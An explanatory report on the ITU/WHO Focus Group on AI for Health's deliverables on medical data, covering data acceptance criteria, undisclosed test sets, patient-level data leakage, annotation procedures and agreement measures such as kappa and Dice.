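# The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health: its guidance on medical data and model training

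## What are these documents, and what became of them?

The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health was an international group of experts that worked from July 2018 to September 2023 on ways to assess medical AI. Medical AI is software that helps to diagnose a disease, decide which patients need attention first, or choose a treatment. Two United Nations agencies ran the group: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications, and the World Health Organization (WHO). The group called its numbered documents "deliverables", or DEL for short. Five of them cover the training of medical AI and the data that developers use to train and test it. The group approved all five on 16 March 2023.

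The idea of a collaboration came up in May 2018 at "AI for Good", an event in Geneva. ITU's *Onboarding document*, a 2021 guide for new members, explains that a technical flaw in health software can affect people's lives, so the software needs thorough checking against international standards. Writing those standards takes specialists in both health care and information technology. Study Group 16, one of the standing committees of ITU's standardization sector (ITU-T), set up the Focus Group at a meeting in Ljubljana that July, and its members first met at WHO's headquarters in September. Anyone could join for free. Thomas Wiegand of Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, chaired the group.

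Working groups covered issues common to all medical AI, such as ethics, regulation and data handling. Topic groups each took one health problem, such as tuberculosis, snakebite or falls among the elderly, and were led by a "topic driver". Competing companies could belong to the same topic group. ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"* web page reports a total of 24 topic groups over the focus group's lifetime.

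The Focus Group aimed to produce guidelines on how to evaluate medical AI and a benchmarking platform, a software service that would test AI systems independently of the companies that made them. Much in the five documents makes sense only with the platform in mind.

### Scoring models on data their developers never see

Suppose a company wants to build software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It gathers thousands of X-rays, and radiologists mark each one as showing the disease or not, which is called annotation. The company then feeds most of the marked images, the training data, to a program that adjusts itself until its answers agree with the radiologists' marks. The adjusted program is called the model. The company keeps the remaining images, the test data, out of training and uses them afterwards to count how often the model is right.

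The count is a reliable measure of the software's performance only if the test images are new to the software. A developer who has the images can tune the software to them, either on purpose or by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Either way, the score is higher than it would be on new patients.

The Focus Group's answer was to keep the test data secret. ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), edited by Shan Xu of the China Academy of Information and Communication Technology, describes an "undisclosed test data set" for each use case as the core of the benchmarking framework. A topic group would define the task and supply data for it. A developer would submit a finished model, and the platform would run it on the secret cases and compare its answers with the labels. The developer would receive a score without ever handling the images.

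Outsiders cannot inspect the hidden set, so they would not notice if its labels were wrong or its patients all came from a single hospital, and either flaw would make the score misleading. Whoever runs such a platform therefore needs strict rules on what data to accept, how experts should label them and who may see them.

### Five documents approved, four archived

The five documents have little legal weight. All are "informative", which in ITU usage means that they offer guidance but impose no requirements. ITU-T's formal standards, called Recommendations, can contain mandatory provisions, which a product must meet before its maker can say that it conforms. (Recommendations are themselves voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.) An informative deliverable has no such provisions, and a Recommendation should refer to it only in the bibliography, as background reading. Manufacturers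 therefore can't earn a certificate of conformity by following DEL5.4, and they can ignore it without breaching any ITU standard.

| Document | Editors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DEL5.1, Data requirements | Marc Lecoultre (MLlab.AI, Switzerland), as acting editor | Criteria for accepting data that others submit to the Focus Group |
| DEL5.3, Data annotation specification | Shan Xu (China Academy of Information and Communication Technology), Harpreet Singh (Indian Council of Medical Research), Sebastian Bosse (Fraunhofer HHI) | General guideline for labelling medical data |
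| DEL5.4, Training and test data specification | Luis Oala (Dotphoton, Switzerland), Pradeep Balachandran (India) | A systematic way to write technical requirements for datasets and to limit errors in them |
| DEL5.5, Data handling | Marc Lecoultre | Compliance with data protection law, and secrecy of the test data |
| DEL6, AI training best practices specification | Xin Ming Sim and Stefan Winkler (AI Singapore) | Good practice in preparing data, training models and documenting them |

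The five documents are written for different readers. DEL5.1 and DEL5.5 are largely rules for a data store that the Focus Group itself planned to keep. DEL5.3, DEL5.4 and DEL6 contain advice that any developer could use, with or without that store.

The original plan was larger, with DEL5, "Data specification", as an umbrella document for six numbered parts. When last updated, in June 2020, DEL5 contained the editors' outlines, aims and reading lists, a call for contributors and a timetable. The group archived it in that state, so today only the overview relates the parts to one another, with a paragraph on each.

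More content was lost with DEL5.2, on data acquisition. It was meant to give countries and health organizations a common framework for collecting public health data from electronic patient records, including how to remove identifying details and merge records that describe the same thing in slightly different ways. The latest draft dated from a meeting in New Delhi in November 2019. According to ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023), the draft's editors did not attend that meeting, held in Geneva in July 2023, and there were concerns about plagiarism in the summary and some sections. The report links to two published articles for comparison but does not conclude whether the draft was plagiarized.

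DEL5.6, on data sharing practices, was to survey how institutions share health data securely and who governs the sharing. It was also to cover "federated" arrangements, in which each hospital keeps its own data and the computation runs on site. The overview's entry for DEL5.6 links to slides from May 2021. The group also archived DEL7.5, which was to demonstrate how the assessment platform worked and was last updated in May 2020.

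DEL5.1 sets conditions for data on arrival, but these losses leave no approved data document devoted to how a clinic should collect data, or to how two institutions that cannot legally pool their patients' records might still work together. The missing sharing guidance mattered because the topic groups were running into the problem it was meant to address. In July 2023 the topic group on disease outbreaks was consulting lawyers about how to show its German data publicly and use them for benchmarking, and the meeting report notes that other topic groups had similar problems.

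### The platform in July 2023

The Open Code Initiative, a team within the Focus Group that Lecoultre also chaired, was responsible for writing the platform's software. It involved more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents. A demonstration site had a public address by 2021. At the Geneva meeting, the Focus Group's last in person, the team reported that it had tried out a prototype in several proofs of concept and was scaling it up. It expected the platform to be operational in time for the Focus Group's successor.

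The software was divided into packages. The storage package took in datasets, stored them and listed them in a catalogue. Lecoultre could demonstrate the storage and the catalogue, but the part that would let data stay with their owners was still in progress. For annotation, the team was integrating a labelling tool from an outside project, VISIAN, and drafting a proposed standard with the editors of DEL5.3. A student from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam showed a second tool, which gives images provisional labels for a person to correct. At the end of the discussion, someone remarked that this step would also need to be benchmarked. The reporting package was to produce a basic report, with a data sheet, a model sheet and a summary, and a version that users could customize.

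The secret-test plan depended on the evaluation package. The developers had built it on EvalAI, an existing platform for AI competitions, and had finished setting up a pipeline that runs each submitted model inside a "container", a sealed software environment cut off from the rest of the system. A secret test needs this isolation because a model with free access to the network could in principle send the data out. Five years into the Focus Group's work and less than three months before it closed, permission settings on Amazon's cloud service were still causing trouble. The team's next steps included working out where and how to make test data available to the container, and developing an example benchmark.

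Staffing may explain part of this. The report mentions one full-time software developer, due to start in October. Luis Oala, who presented the package, said the team had learned how much work it takes to maintain a platform, and the meeting discussed how to attract more people. Some topic groups were looking for alternatives. The malaria group was moving its challenge to Codabench, a public site for such competitions, to reach a wider community. Henry Hoffmann of the company Ada Health, who led the symptom assessment group, thought a neutral organization would be needed to collect the data and run the benchmarking, a role that a platform under ITU and WHO had been meant to fill.

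### After the Focus Group

On 5 July 2023, the last day of the Geneva meeting, ITU and WHO launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health with a third UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). They did so because the work had come to need a long-term institution, according to WHO's web page *Global Initiative on AI for Health*. The Focus Group closed on 30 September, and its unfinished work passed to the Initiative. GI-AI4H's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* (2023) records nearly 400 participants from 42 countries at the Initiative's first meeting, held in Riyadh that autumn. The Focus Group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, followed in 2025. It summarizes each of the data documents in one paragraph and still uses the future tense to describe how data "will be handled, once accepted".

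The second meeting took place in Singapore in March 2025, with 151 participants. There the Initiative's working group on data adopted a programme rather different from the Focus Group's. GI-AI4H (2025) reports that the programme centres on Croissant, an existing format for describing datasets so that software can identify a value as a date, a diagnosis or a dosage. The working group wants a health version of Croissant, then a searchable index of health datasets, then a protocol for exchanging data and models with digital signatures and licence terms. Joint testing of models across several health systems comes last because it is the most expensive of the four goals. Resources were uncertain, and the group relied on volunteers and contributions in kind.

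The group also endorsed what it called a "lazy infrastructure," in which datasets stay on their current servers and the index points to them. Data would be stored centrally only for particular uses. The report's example is a centralized benchmarking platform, which had been the Focus Group's main purpose. The Initiative's working group on evaluation said that it would not certify or evaluate specific products. It intends to give governments toolkits for doing their own evaluations.

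The third meeting, in Hangzhou in September 2026, drew more than 700 participants from 41 countries. WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a reprinted WHO press release, lists priorities for 2026–2027 that include integrated guidance on evaluating AI, standards for describing and exchanging health data, and a "benchmarking challenge" to explore how to evaluate models on real patient data without moving sensitive information out of the institutions that hold it. As in the 2018 idea, developers would not see the test cases, but the hospital would keep them and would not have to send them to a central body.

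There is no sign that any of the five documents has been revised. ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the official list of the group's publications, shows only a 2023 edition of each. The plans that the data working group made in Singapore do not include a new edition, although one participant there named guidance on data annotation as an example of the concrete products the group ought to deliver. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes the Initiative as building on the Focus Group's 36 deliverables, but that description does not commit anyone to updating them. There is also no evidence that any of the five has become an ITU-T Recommendation. This is less certain, because the official list covers only the Focus Group's own output and would not include a Recommendation that a study group had drafted from one of the five.

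Evidence that the platform operates as planned is also missing. The summary of the Singapore meeting describes the Open Code project as a public-good platform with open-source tools for annotation, federated learning and regulatory review, so the software outlived the Focus Group. But neither that summary nor the press release on Hangzhou mentions any model scored on undisclosed test data. In late 2026 the Initiative was still describing its benchmarking as an exploration.

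## What must be stated about a dataset, and how must it be protected?

DEL5.1, published as ITU's *Data requirements* (2023), sets the criteria for accepting a dataset offered to the Focus Group, such as a hospital's chest X-rays for testing tuberculosis software. It classes each criterion as mandatory, conditional or recommended.

### What a donor has to disclose

Much of the mandatory tier concerns where the data came from. The hospital has to name the people who collected the X-rays, labelled them and checked their quality. It must also state why it collected them and who owns them. It must describe the procedure in enough detail for an independent institution to gather additional secret test cases in the same way. The hospital must also explain any processing, including how it handled missing or uncertain values, because whoever receives the file can't otherwise tell a gap filled with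 an average from a real measurement. An independent specialist must have validated the data and the labels, especially if software produced the labels.

The hospital must also keep the test images secret, describe how it has protected them, and list everyone with past, current or future access. If a radiologist put the images in a public teaching archive five years ago, developers may already have trained on them, and later precautions can't make them secret again.

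The conditional tier mainly covers data from people, which includes nearly all health data. Donors must follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on humans. They need approval from the local ethics committee, where applicable, and each person's written consent to the collection, processing and sharing of the data. They must also explain how they anonymized the data (permanently removed identifying details) or pseudonymized them (replaced those details with a code that someone can still trace back to the person). The first version, ITU's *Draft criteria for data to be accepted by the Focus Group* (2018), asked for written consent "if applicable", but DEL5.1 drops those words. Read literally, DEL5.1 excludes an archive of old X-rays whose patients nobody can now contact, even if an ethics committee has waived consent.

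The 2018 draft also required donors to describe potential biases and to provide enough secret test data for a statistically valid result. ITU's *Updated FG-AI4H data acceptance and handling policy* (2019) moved both requirements to the recommended tier, where they remain in DEL5.1. According to the text, bias is hard to avoid even among experts, since hospital diagnoses may lean towards whatever health insurers reimburse. That seems a better reason to require every donor to describe bias than to make the description optional.

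The size of the dataset matters just as much. If a test set contains 20 people with tuberculosis and a model detects 18 of them, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 detected out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 93%. A benchmark using the smaller set could not distinguish a good product from a mediocre one. DEL5.1 suggests finding more donors when there is too little data. Accepting a small donation makes sense if it will join a larger pool, but there is no mandatory minimum size for the pool either.

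### Donors who also build models

Some organizations that hold well-labelled data also develop AI, and DEL5.1 describes three dilemmas this creates. For example, companies A, B and C might each donate X-rays and submit a model. If the platform tests every model on the pooled data, A's model will be tested on images that A already has, along with their labels, so its score will mean little.

The platform could exclude data donors from the benchmark, but companies would then keep their data to themselves, because donating it would mean giving up the chance of a score. The topic groups could hardly do without that data. ITU's final report lists obtaining an undisclosed test set among the eye-disease group's remaining tasks.

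If the platform instead tested A's model only on data from B and C, A's images would affect only its rivals' scores, so A would gain by donating blurred or wrongly labelled ones. The scores would also be hard to compare, because each model would be tested on a different set of cases.

DEL5.1 leaves all this to the topic drivers. The 2018 draft excluded everyone who contributed data and called for unspecified incentives to keep donations coming. The 2019 policy replaced that decision with the three dilemmas, which the 2023 documents repeat almost word for word.

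The mandatory tier offers some protection, since an independent specialist should catch wrong labels. But a specialist would have no grounds for rejecting correctly labelled images for being unusually difficult, because a good test needs some difficult cases. Publishing each model's score separately for each donor's data would at least expose a donor whose images were far harder than everyone else's. A neutral body that collected its own data, as Henry Hoffmann suggested in Geneva, would remove the incentive, but it would need funding.

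### Fifty properties to define

DEL5.4, published as ITU's *Training and test data specification* (2023), consists mostly of tables containing 50 numbered requirements in nine groups.

| Group | Requirements | Examples of what to define |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 1–5 | Device, firmware, operating system, collection protocol |
| Management | 6–10 | Types of source, file names, backups, metadata |
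| Quality | 11–25 | Size, format, range of values, bias factors, labelling protocol, security |
| Loading and preprocessing | 26–30 | Import tools, noise filters, treatment of outliers and missing values |
| Visualization | 31–32 | Summary statistics, plots |
| Transformation | 33–37 | Rescaling, thresholding, merging of datasets |
| Feature selection | 38–43 | Input variables, class labels |
| Training and test configuration | 44–49 | Method and proportions of the split |
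| Test data quality | 50 | Quality test performed on the test data |

Nearly all of the 50 requirements have the same form as number 11, "Data specification SHALL define the data size". Number 20 requires the specification to define "the data bias factors, if any", which DEL5.1, approved on the same day, only recommends. None of the requirements sets a minimum size or a maximum rate of labelling errors, so a dataset of 12 images can satisfy number 11 as long as the specification states its size.

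It is reasonable for DEL5.4 not to set thresholds itself, because it is a guide to writing specifications, and a threshold that suits photographs of snakebites would be wrong for heart traces. Disclosure can also help readers spot problems without a threshold. ITU's *AI technical test specification* (2022), a draft of another deliverable, warns that medical data have strong device-specific properties that a model can learn. If a specification shows that all the X-rays with tuberculosis came from one machine and all the healthy ones from another, a reader can suspect that the model has learned to recognize the machine. But DEL5.4 does not tell topic groups or developers to set their own thresholds either, so a dataset can meet all 50 requirements and still be useless.

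Requirement 50 comes closest to setting a goal, but the goal is mistaken. It calls for testing the quality of the test data to reduce noise and variance and "to maximize the performance accuracy of ML algorithm". Test data are meant to measure accuracy, and anyone who adjusts them to maximize it could simply delete the hard cases.

The examples add to the problem because they include training and testing on the same dataset. A model can score perfectly on cases it has memorized. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize Alzheimer's disease in brain scans of 200 people. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and 69% of images from people outside the training set. The example also contradicts DEL5.4's own definition, which requires a test dataset to differ from the training dataset.

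The example may come from a web tutorial, Machine Learning Mastery's *How To Choose The Right Test Options When Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, online since at least March 2014. The tutorial ends with a list of six options: testing a model on the data that trained it, a single split into training and test data, repeated splits, cross-validation (in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn), repeated cross-validation and checks of statistical significance. Requirement 50 has the same six in the same order, though DEL5.4 does not list the tutorial among its references. The tutorial explains that the first option gives no indication of how a model will perform on new data, but DEL5.4 includes the option without this warning.

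### One patient on both sides of the split

A less obvious problem is that requirements 44 to 46 require disclosure of the method of dividing the data and the percentages that go to training and testing, but not of whether all of a patient's images stay in the same set.

Take 100 patients with ten images each. A program assigns every image independently, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. The probability that all ten of a patient's images land in training is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The probability that all ten land in the test set is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. So the probability that a patient has images on both sides is

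1 − 0.8^10 − 0.2^10 ≈ 0.893,

which means about 89 of the 100 patients. The test set itself is in an even worse state. A test image has no companion in the training data only if the patient's other nine images also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about one in two million. In practice, the model is never tested on a new patient. A developer who assigned 80 whole patients to training and 20 to testing would report exactly the same percentages, so a reader of the specification could not tell the two designs apart.

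The overlap is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its test score. Images of one person show the same anatomy and often come from the same scanner with the same settings. A model can learn to recognize the person and repeat that person's diagnosis from the training data, without learning much about the disease.

Yagis and colleagues showed this by randomly labelling each of the 200 people "patient" or "healthy", so that there was nothing to learn, and training three networks. When they split the data by person, accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance. When they split it by image slice, accuracy was between 94% and 96%. With the true labels, splitting by slice raised accuracy from between 66% and 69% to at least 94%. The inflation was greater in groups of 34 people, from under 60% to about 99%, which is worrying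 because small datasets are common in the field.

Recent studies have found effects of very different sizes. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) divided 3,064 images from 233 patients into five parts and tested on each in turn. Splitting by image put 224 of the patients in more than one part and raised balanced accuracy, the average detection rate across three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. One network rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cut its apparent error by more than two-thirds. Li and Oluwadare could not separate the effect of patient identity from that of shared anatomy or scanning conditions. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment on tissue images by Bussola and colleagues in which the inflation reached 41 points.

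Even a small inflation in test accuracy can mislead developers. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a public collection of 27,558 blood cell images taken from only about 200 slides. Accuracy was 97.1% when the images were split by cell and 95.6% when they were split by slide, which kept each slide's cells together. That difference was within the variation between training runs. But one design change that seemed to improve performance on images from another site by 7 points under the leaky split by cell improved it by only 1.8 points under the split by slide, where results varied by 5.5 points between runs. A team that relied on the leaky split would have adopted a feature with no proven benefit.

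Reviews disagree about how common the mistake is today. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. The 27 that confirmed splitting by person had a mean accuracy of 78.5%, while the six at high risk of leakage had a mean of 97.1%. The studies also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The share of high-risk studies fell from two-thirds in 2016–2019 to under a tenth in 2022–2023, but the earlier period contained only three studies. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting by patient.

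Developers can split a dataset by patient only if they know which images belong to whom. The metadata examples in DEL5.4's requirement 10 include the place and time of creation and an identifier for each data point, but no patient identifier. Some public datasets lack one too. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used an archive of 1,224 images from 230 patients that does not link images to patients, so a split by patient was impossible. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined popular brain tumour collections that had lost their patient identifiers when people copied them from site to site. They matched images to the original release and found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace shared a patient with the training data. Deleting near-identical copies from the test set changed balanced accuracy by less than one point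 on average, so a developer who removed the duplicates and saw a stable score might wrongly conclude that the test was sound.

The Focus Group's secret test would not have prevented this kind of leakage. DEL5.1 defines the undisclosed test data as the received data that remains after the public part is removed. If the platform's operators split the data by image, developers would train on public images of patients who also appear in the secret test. DEL5.4 would fix this if it also required operators to keep all of a patient's data in the same set and to state how many patients are in each set.

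### From licence to erasure

DEL5.5, published as ITU's *Data handling* (2023), covers what happens to a dataset after the Focus Group has accepted it. The hospital with the 5,000 X-rays would first sign a licence agreement on their use and ownership. It would then send them over a trusted network or, failing that, as encrypted files over the internet. It could also send an encrypted disk.

When files arrive, the system would verify each one's digital signature and checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. DEL5.5 calls for the system to reject or remove corrupt data, which it describes as "inaccurate or incomplete". A checksum can show that a file changed in transit, but not that a radiologist misread an X-ray. Rejecting all incomplete data would also conflict with DEL5.1, which allows gaps if the donor explains them.

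The images would next stay in a temporary store while staff checked for abnormalities. They would then move to the main system, with an encrypted backup at another site. Users would have to prove their identity before each session, and a database would record which data each user may see. Developers would receive only the public data. DEL5.5 adds that the party that supplied the secret data "might" be restricted too, but denying it the public images would not remove its access to the secret ones it already holds. The system would log every viewing, copy, printout and export, including refused attempts.

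These precautions are sensible, but most of them are optional. DEL5.5 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires compliance with applicable regulations, but only recommends encryption, access control, logging and keeping undisclosed test data undisclosed. Detailed rules for users were still "to be defined in a reference document", as they had been in the 2019 policy.

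Privacy laws differ between countries, so DEL5.5 proposes covering the most restrictive provisions to let as many institutions as possible share data. This works when one law is simply stricter than another. If one country requires the removal of names and another also requires the removal of birth dates, the platform can remove both. But a single central copy could not satisfy laws that conflict, for example if one country required erasure after five years and another required the operator to keep records for ten, or if a third forbade health data to leave its territory.

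Strict data protection also makes the test worse. Without patients' age and sex, nobody can check whether a model works equally well for different groups, and without a patient code, nobody can keep one person's images together. A random code for each patient would solve the second problem, but in some countries the data might then no longer count as anonymous.

The data is most at risk during evaluation. A model cannot ordinarily read encrypted images, so the system must decrypt them while it runs software written by an outside company. DEL5.5 acknowledges the danger in one sentence, "We should ensure non-disclosure of the data during this critical phase," but does not explain how to do this. The platform's developers were working on a sealed container that would stop a model from sending images out, but the scores must still leave the container, and they can reveal information about the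 images.

ITU's draft test specification calls the resulting attack "leaderboard probing" and mentions dummy models that uncover properties of the hidden data. For example, a developer could submit a program that answers "tuberculosis" for every X-ray. Its accuracy would equal the share of X-rays in the secret set that show tuberculosis. The developer could change the answer for one image and resubmit. If the score rose, that person did not have tuberculosis. With exact scores and unlimited attempts, about 1,000 submissions would reveal the labels of 1,000 cases. Limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores would make this much harder, but DEL5.5 includes neither measure.

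The risk grows the longer a test set is kept, and DEL5.5 recommends keeping data so that models can be retested if someone creates a new benchmark. It also recommends secure erasure "when required" under a data destruction policy, but does not include such a policy. These two aims conflict when a patient withdraws consent. If the hospital has to delete 30 X-rays, the test set changes, and a new model's score is not strictly comparable with the old ones. The Focus Group knew about this problem. In a template it gave to topic drivers in 2020, ITU asked how they would protect privacy in light of longer retention, deletion requests and the need for consent, but it left the answer to them.

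An operator could handle deletions by numbering each version of the test set and rerunning the stored models on the reduced version. The operator would then have to keep every submitted model in working order and maintain careful version records. DEL5.1 lists its question about how donors handle data versions as recommended.

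## How should data be labelled and models trained?

If radiologists have mislabelled some X-rays in a secret test, a model loses points for reading those images correctly. DEL5.3, published as ITU's *Data annotation specification* (2023), contains a labelling procedure meant to catch such mistakes. DEL6 covers training a model on the labelled data.

### Annotators, arbitrators and reviewers

Several annotators first label each image independently. The project decides how many it needs, and they can be doctors or people trained for the task. To save money, a project can use a single annotator who passes the difficult cases on.

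If the annotators disagree by more than the project allows, a more experienced person arbitrates, for example a doctor with more than three years in the field. Unresolved cases go to an expert reviewer, for example one with at least five years' experience. The reviewer either confirms a final answer or sends the case back to a different arbitrator. DEL5.3 sets no limit on how many times a case can be sent back.

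At each stage, a label must pass a consistency test to be kept, and each project chooses its own measure and threshold. The document contradicts itself on what happens to labels that fail. Under clause 8.2 they go to arbitration, but under clause 8.4 the annotation "will be discarded". Perhaps only the rejected label is discarded and the image still goes to the arbitrator. But clause 7 allows projects to relabel unsuitable annotations or delete them from the dataset, and a project short of senior doctors' time has an obvious reason to delete them.

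Deleting disputed images makes a test too easy, because doctors tend to disagree about the hard ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, analysed 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read. Google's Gemini 3 matched the majority's judgement of whether the heart was enlarged for 75% of all the images, but for 91% of the 162 on which all five radiologists agreed. Keeping only those 162 would also have removed most of the images showing an enlarged heart, since the majority saw one in 151 of the 500 images but in only six of the 162. A program that always answered "not enlarged" would detect no cases, yet it would score 96% on the smaller set, higher than Gemini 3.

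Keeping the disputed images also causes a problem, because when radiologists split three to two, the majority label is not much better than a random guess. A good model is then unlikely to score much higher than a bad one. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

Projects can also try to settle disagreements between annotators before discarding any items. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes this approach in an appendix, for a test of a language model on cancer patients' records. Two annotators agreed on 326 of 500 items, an adjudicator settled another 143, and the project excluded the remaining 31. Discarding every item without direct agreement would have removed 174. In 39% of the adjudicated cases the two answers were equivalent, and in another 36% the difference had no clinical importance.

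### What to record with the labels

DEL5.3 recommends storing metadata, or background information, with the labels:

| Type | Recommended content |
|---|---|
| General | Institution, responsible investigator, dates, privacy rules, use case |
| Annotation procedure | Number of annotators, expert group, tools, agreement achieved, method of merging labels, vocabulary |
| Acquisition | Device model, frame or sampling rate |
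| Each case | Identification code, patient's age and gender, symptoms or diagnosis |
| Annotation | Class labels, coordinates or labelled words, depending on the task |

The list does not include each annotator's individual labels, which are needed to report scores by level of agreement later. It also has no code for each patient, and neither do DEL5.4's examples of metadata. However, the file names in an annex on endoscopy begin with a patient number, which would allow a split by patient.

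An entry on what the annotators could see would also be useful. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled 650 X-rays without the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the written reports on those X-rays, which reflect what the reporting doctor knew about the patient. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed which model ranked best. A developer who knows only that "two radiologists and an arbitrator" produced the labels cannot anticipate this.

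### Measuring agreement

For classification, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows tuberculosis, DEL5.3 recommends Cohen's kappa and three related measures. Kappa corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. Suppose two doctors grade 100 images:

| | Doctor B: positive | Doctor B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: positive | 5 | 5 |
| Doctor A: negative | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 images, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. But each doctor calls only ten images positive. If they had handed out those grades at random, both would have said "positive" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the images and "negative" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.82, and

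κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The doctors' 90% agreement looks good mainly because most of the images are plainly negative. If they had agreed on 45 positive and 45 negative images, kappa would be 0.80 with the same raw agreement. So a kappa threshold that works in a clinic where many patients are sick may be far too strict for a screening programme.

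Kappa also measures agreement across a whole batch of images, so a value of 0.44 can show that annotators disagree too often but not which labels to accept. A project needs another rule for that, such as sending every split decision to the arbitrator, and DEL5.3 does not provide one.

For outlines, the recommended measures are Dice's coefficient and the Jaccard index, and these do work on single images. If two doctors each outline a tumour of 100 pixels and the outlines share 80 pixels, then

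Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 160 / 200 = 0.80

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67.

The same pair of outlines would pass a threshold of 0.7 on Dice and fail it on Jaccard.

A sensible threshold for agreement also depends on what the doctors are outlining. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* cites Dice scores of 0.79 to 0.96 between people outlining blood vessels in the eye. For lesions, the study found that experts who had marked the same one disagreed on half of the pixels, which corresponds to a Dice score of roughly 0.67. On average, more than a third of the lesions were marked by only one of the three specialists. A project that applied a threshold suited to blood vessels and discarded every outline below it would lose many of the lesions it wanted to study.

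### The error in weighted kappa

Some grades have an order, such as mild, moderate and severe. Weighted kappa treats a confusion between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between opposite ends of the scale. DEL5.3 prints the formula as

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij x_ij) / (Σ w_ij m_ij),

where x_ij is the number of images that one doctor put in class i and the other in class j, m_ij is the number expected by chance, and w_ij is a weight. The formula subtracts the weighted total from 1, so the weights have to be penalties. They should be 0 on the diagonal, where the doctors agree, and grow with the distance between the grades. The explanation beside the formula prescribes weights of 1 on the diagonal and less than 1 elsewhere.

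Suppose two doctors agree on all 100 images, with 50 in each of two classes. Chance alone would put 25 images in each of the four cells. With weights of 1 on the diagonal and 0 off it, the formula gives

κ = 1 − 100/50 = −1,

when the correct answer is 1. Two doctors who disagreed on every image would get 1 − 0/50 = 1, a perfect score. Standard statistical software uses the right weights, so the error mainly threatens teams that write their own code from the document. Such a team would accept the labels it ought to reject.

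### Do disagreements harm models, and does arbitration help?

In Glasgow, 11 intensive care consultants each scored the same 60 sets of patient readings from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues trained a separate model on each consultant's scores and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from an outside database, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die. Agreement between pairs of models was low, with an average kappa of 0.255, so a patient's rating depended heavily on which consultant had supplied the training labels.

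The team counted an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death. A majority vote of all 11 consultants did not solve the problem. A model trained on that vote had an F1 score, a measure of correct classification from 0 to 1, of 0.254. The score rose to 0.438 when only the consultants whose scoring a model could reproduce well had a vote.

The test was harsh because 60 cases is a small training set and the consultants had judged how ill patients were, not whether they would leave or die within the hour. The selective vote had only a slight advantage when the test used five hours of readings per patient and looser cut-offs. Selecting consultants in this way is also risky, because a doctor who consistently applies a crude rule is easy for a model to imitate. Sylolypavan and colleagues could not directly test arbitration by a senior colleague, because the anonymous data did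 not show who was senior.

A study of eye disease provides better evidence on arbitration. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for damage caused by diabetes. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A majority vote of their original grades missed 11.9% of the cases rated moderate or worse in the final consensus. The comparison cannot prove the consensus right, because it used the consensus as the reference standard, but many of the disagreements had concrete causes, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. The method also differs from DEL5.3's, in which a single arbitrator decides.

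Discussion can also help before the main labelling begins. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, a consensus meeting cut disagreement about glaucoma damage from 39% to 23%. DEL5.3 similarly recommends a shared guide with examples whose labels experts have already settled.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared discarding disputed labels with arbitrating them, using chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in 1,741 passages. They agreed unanimously on 77% of the passages, but only six of these contained errors. Judged on the agreed passages alone, GPT-5 seemed useless as an automatic error checker because, although it found five of the six errors, only 2% of the passages it flagged contained errors.

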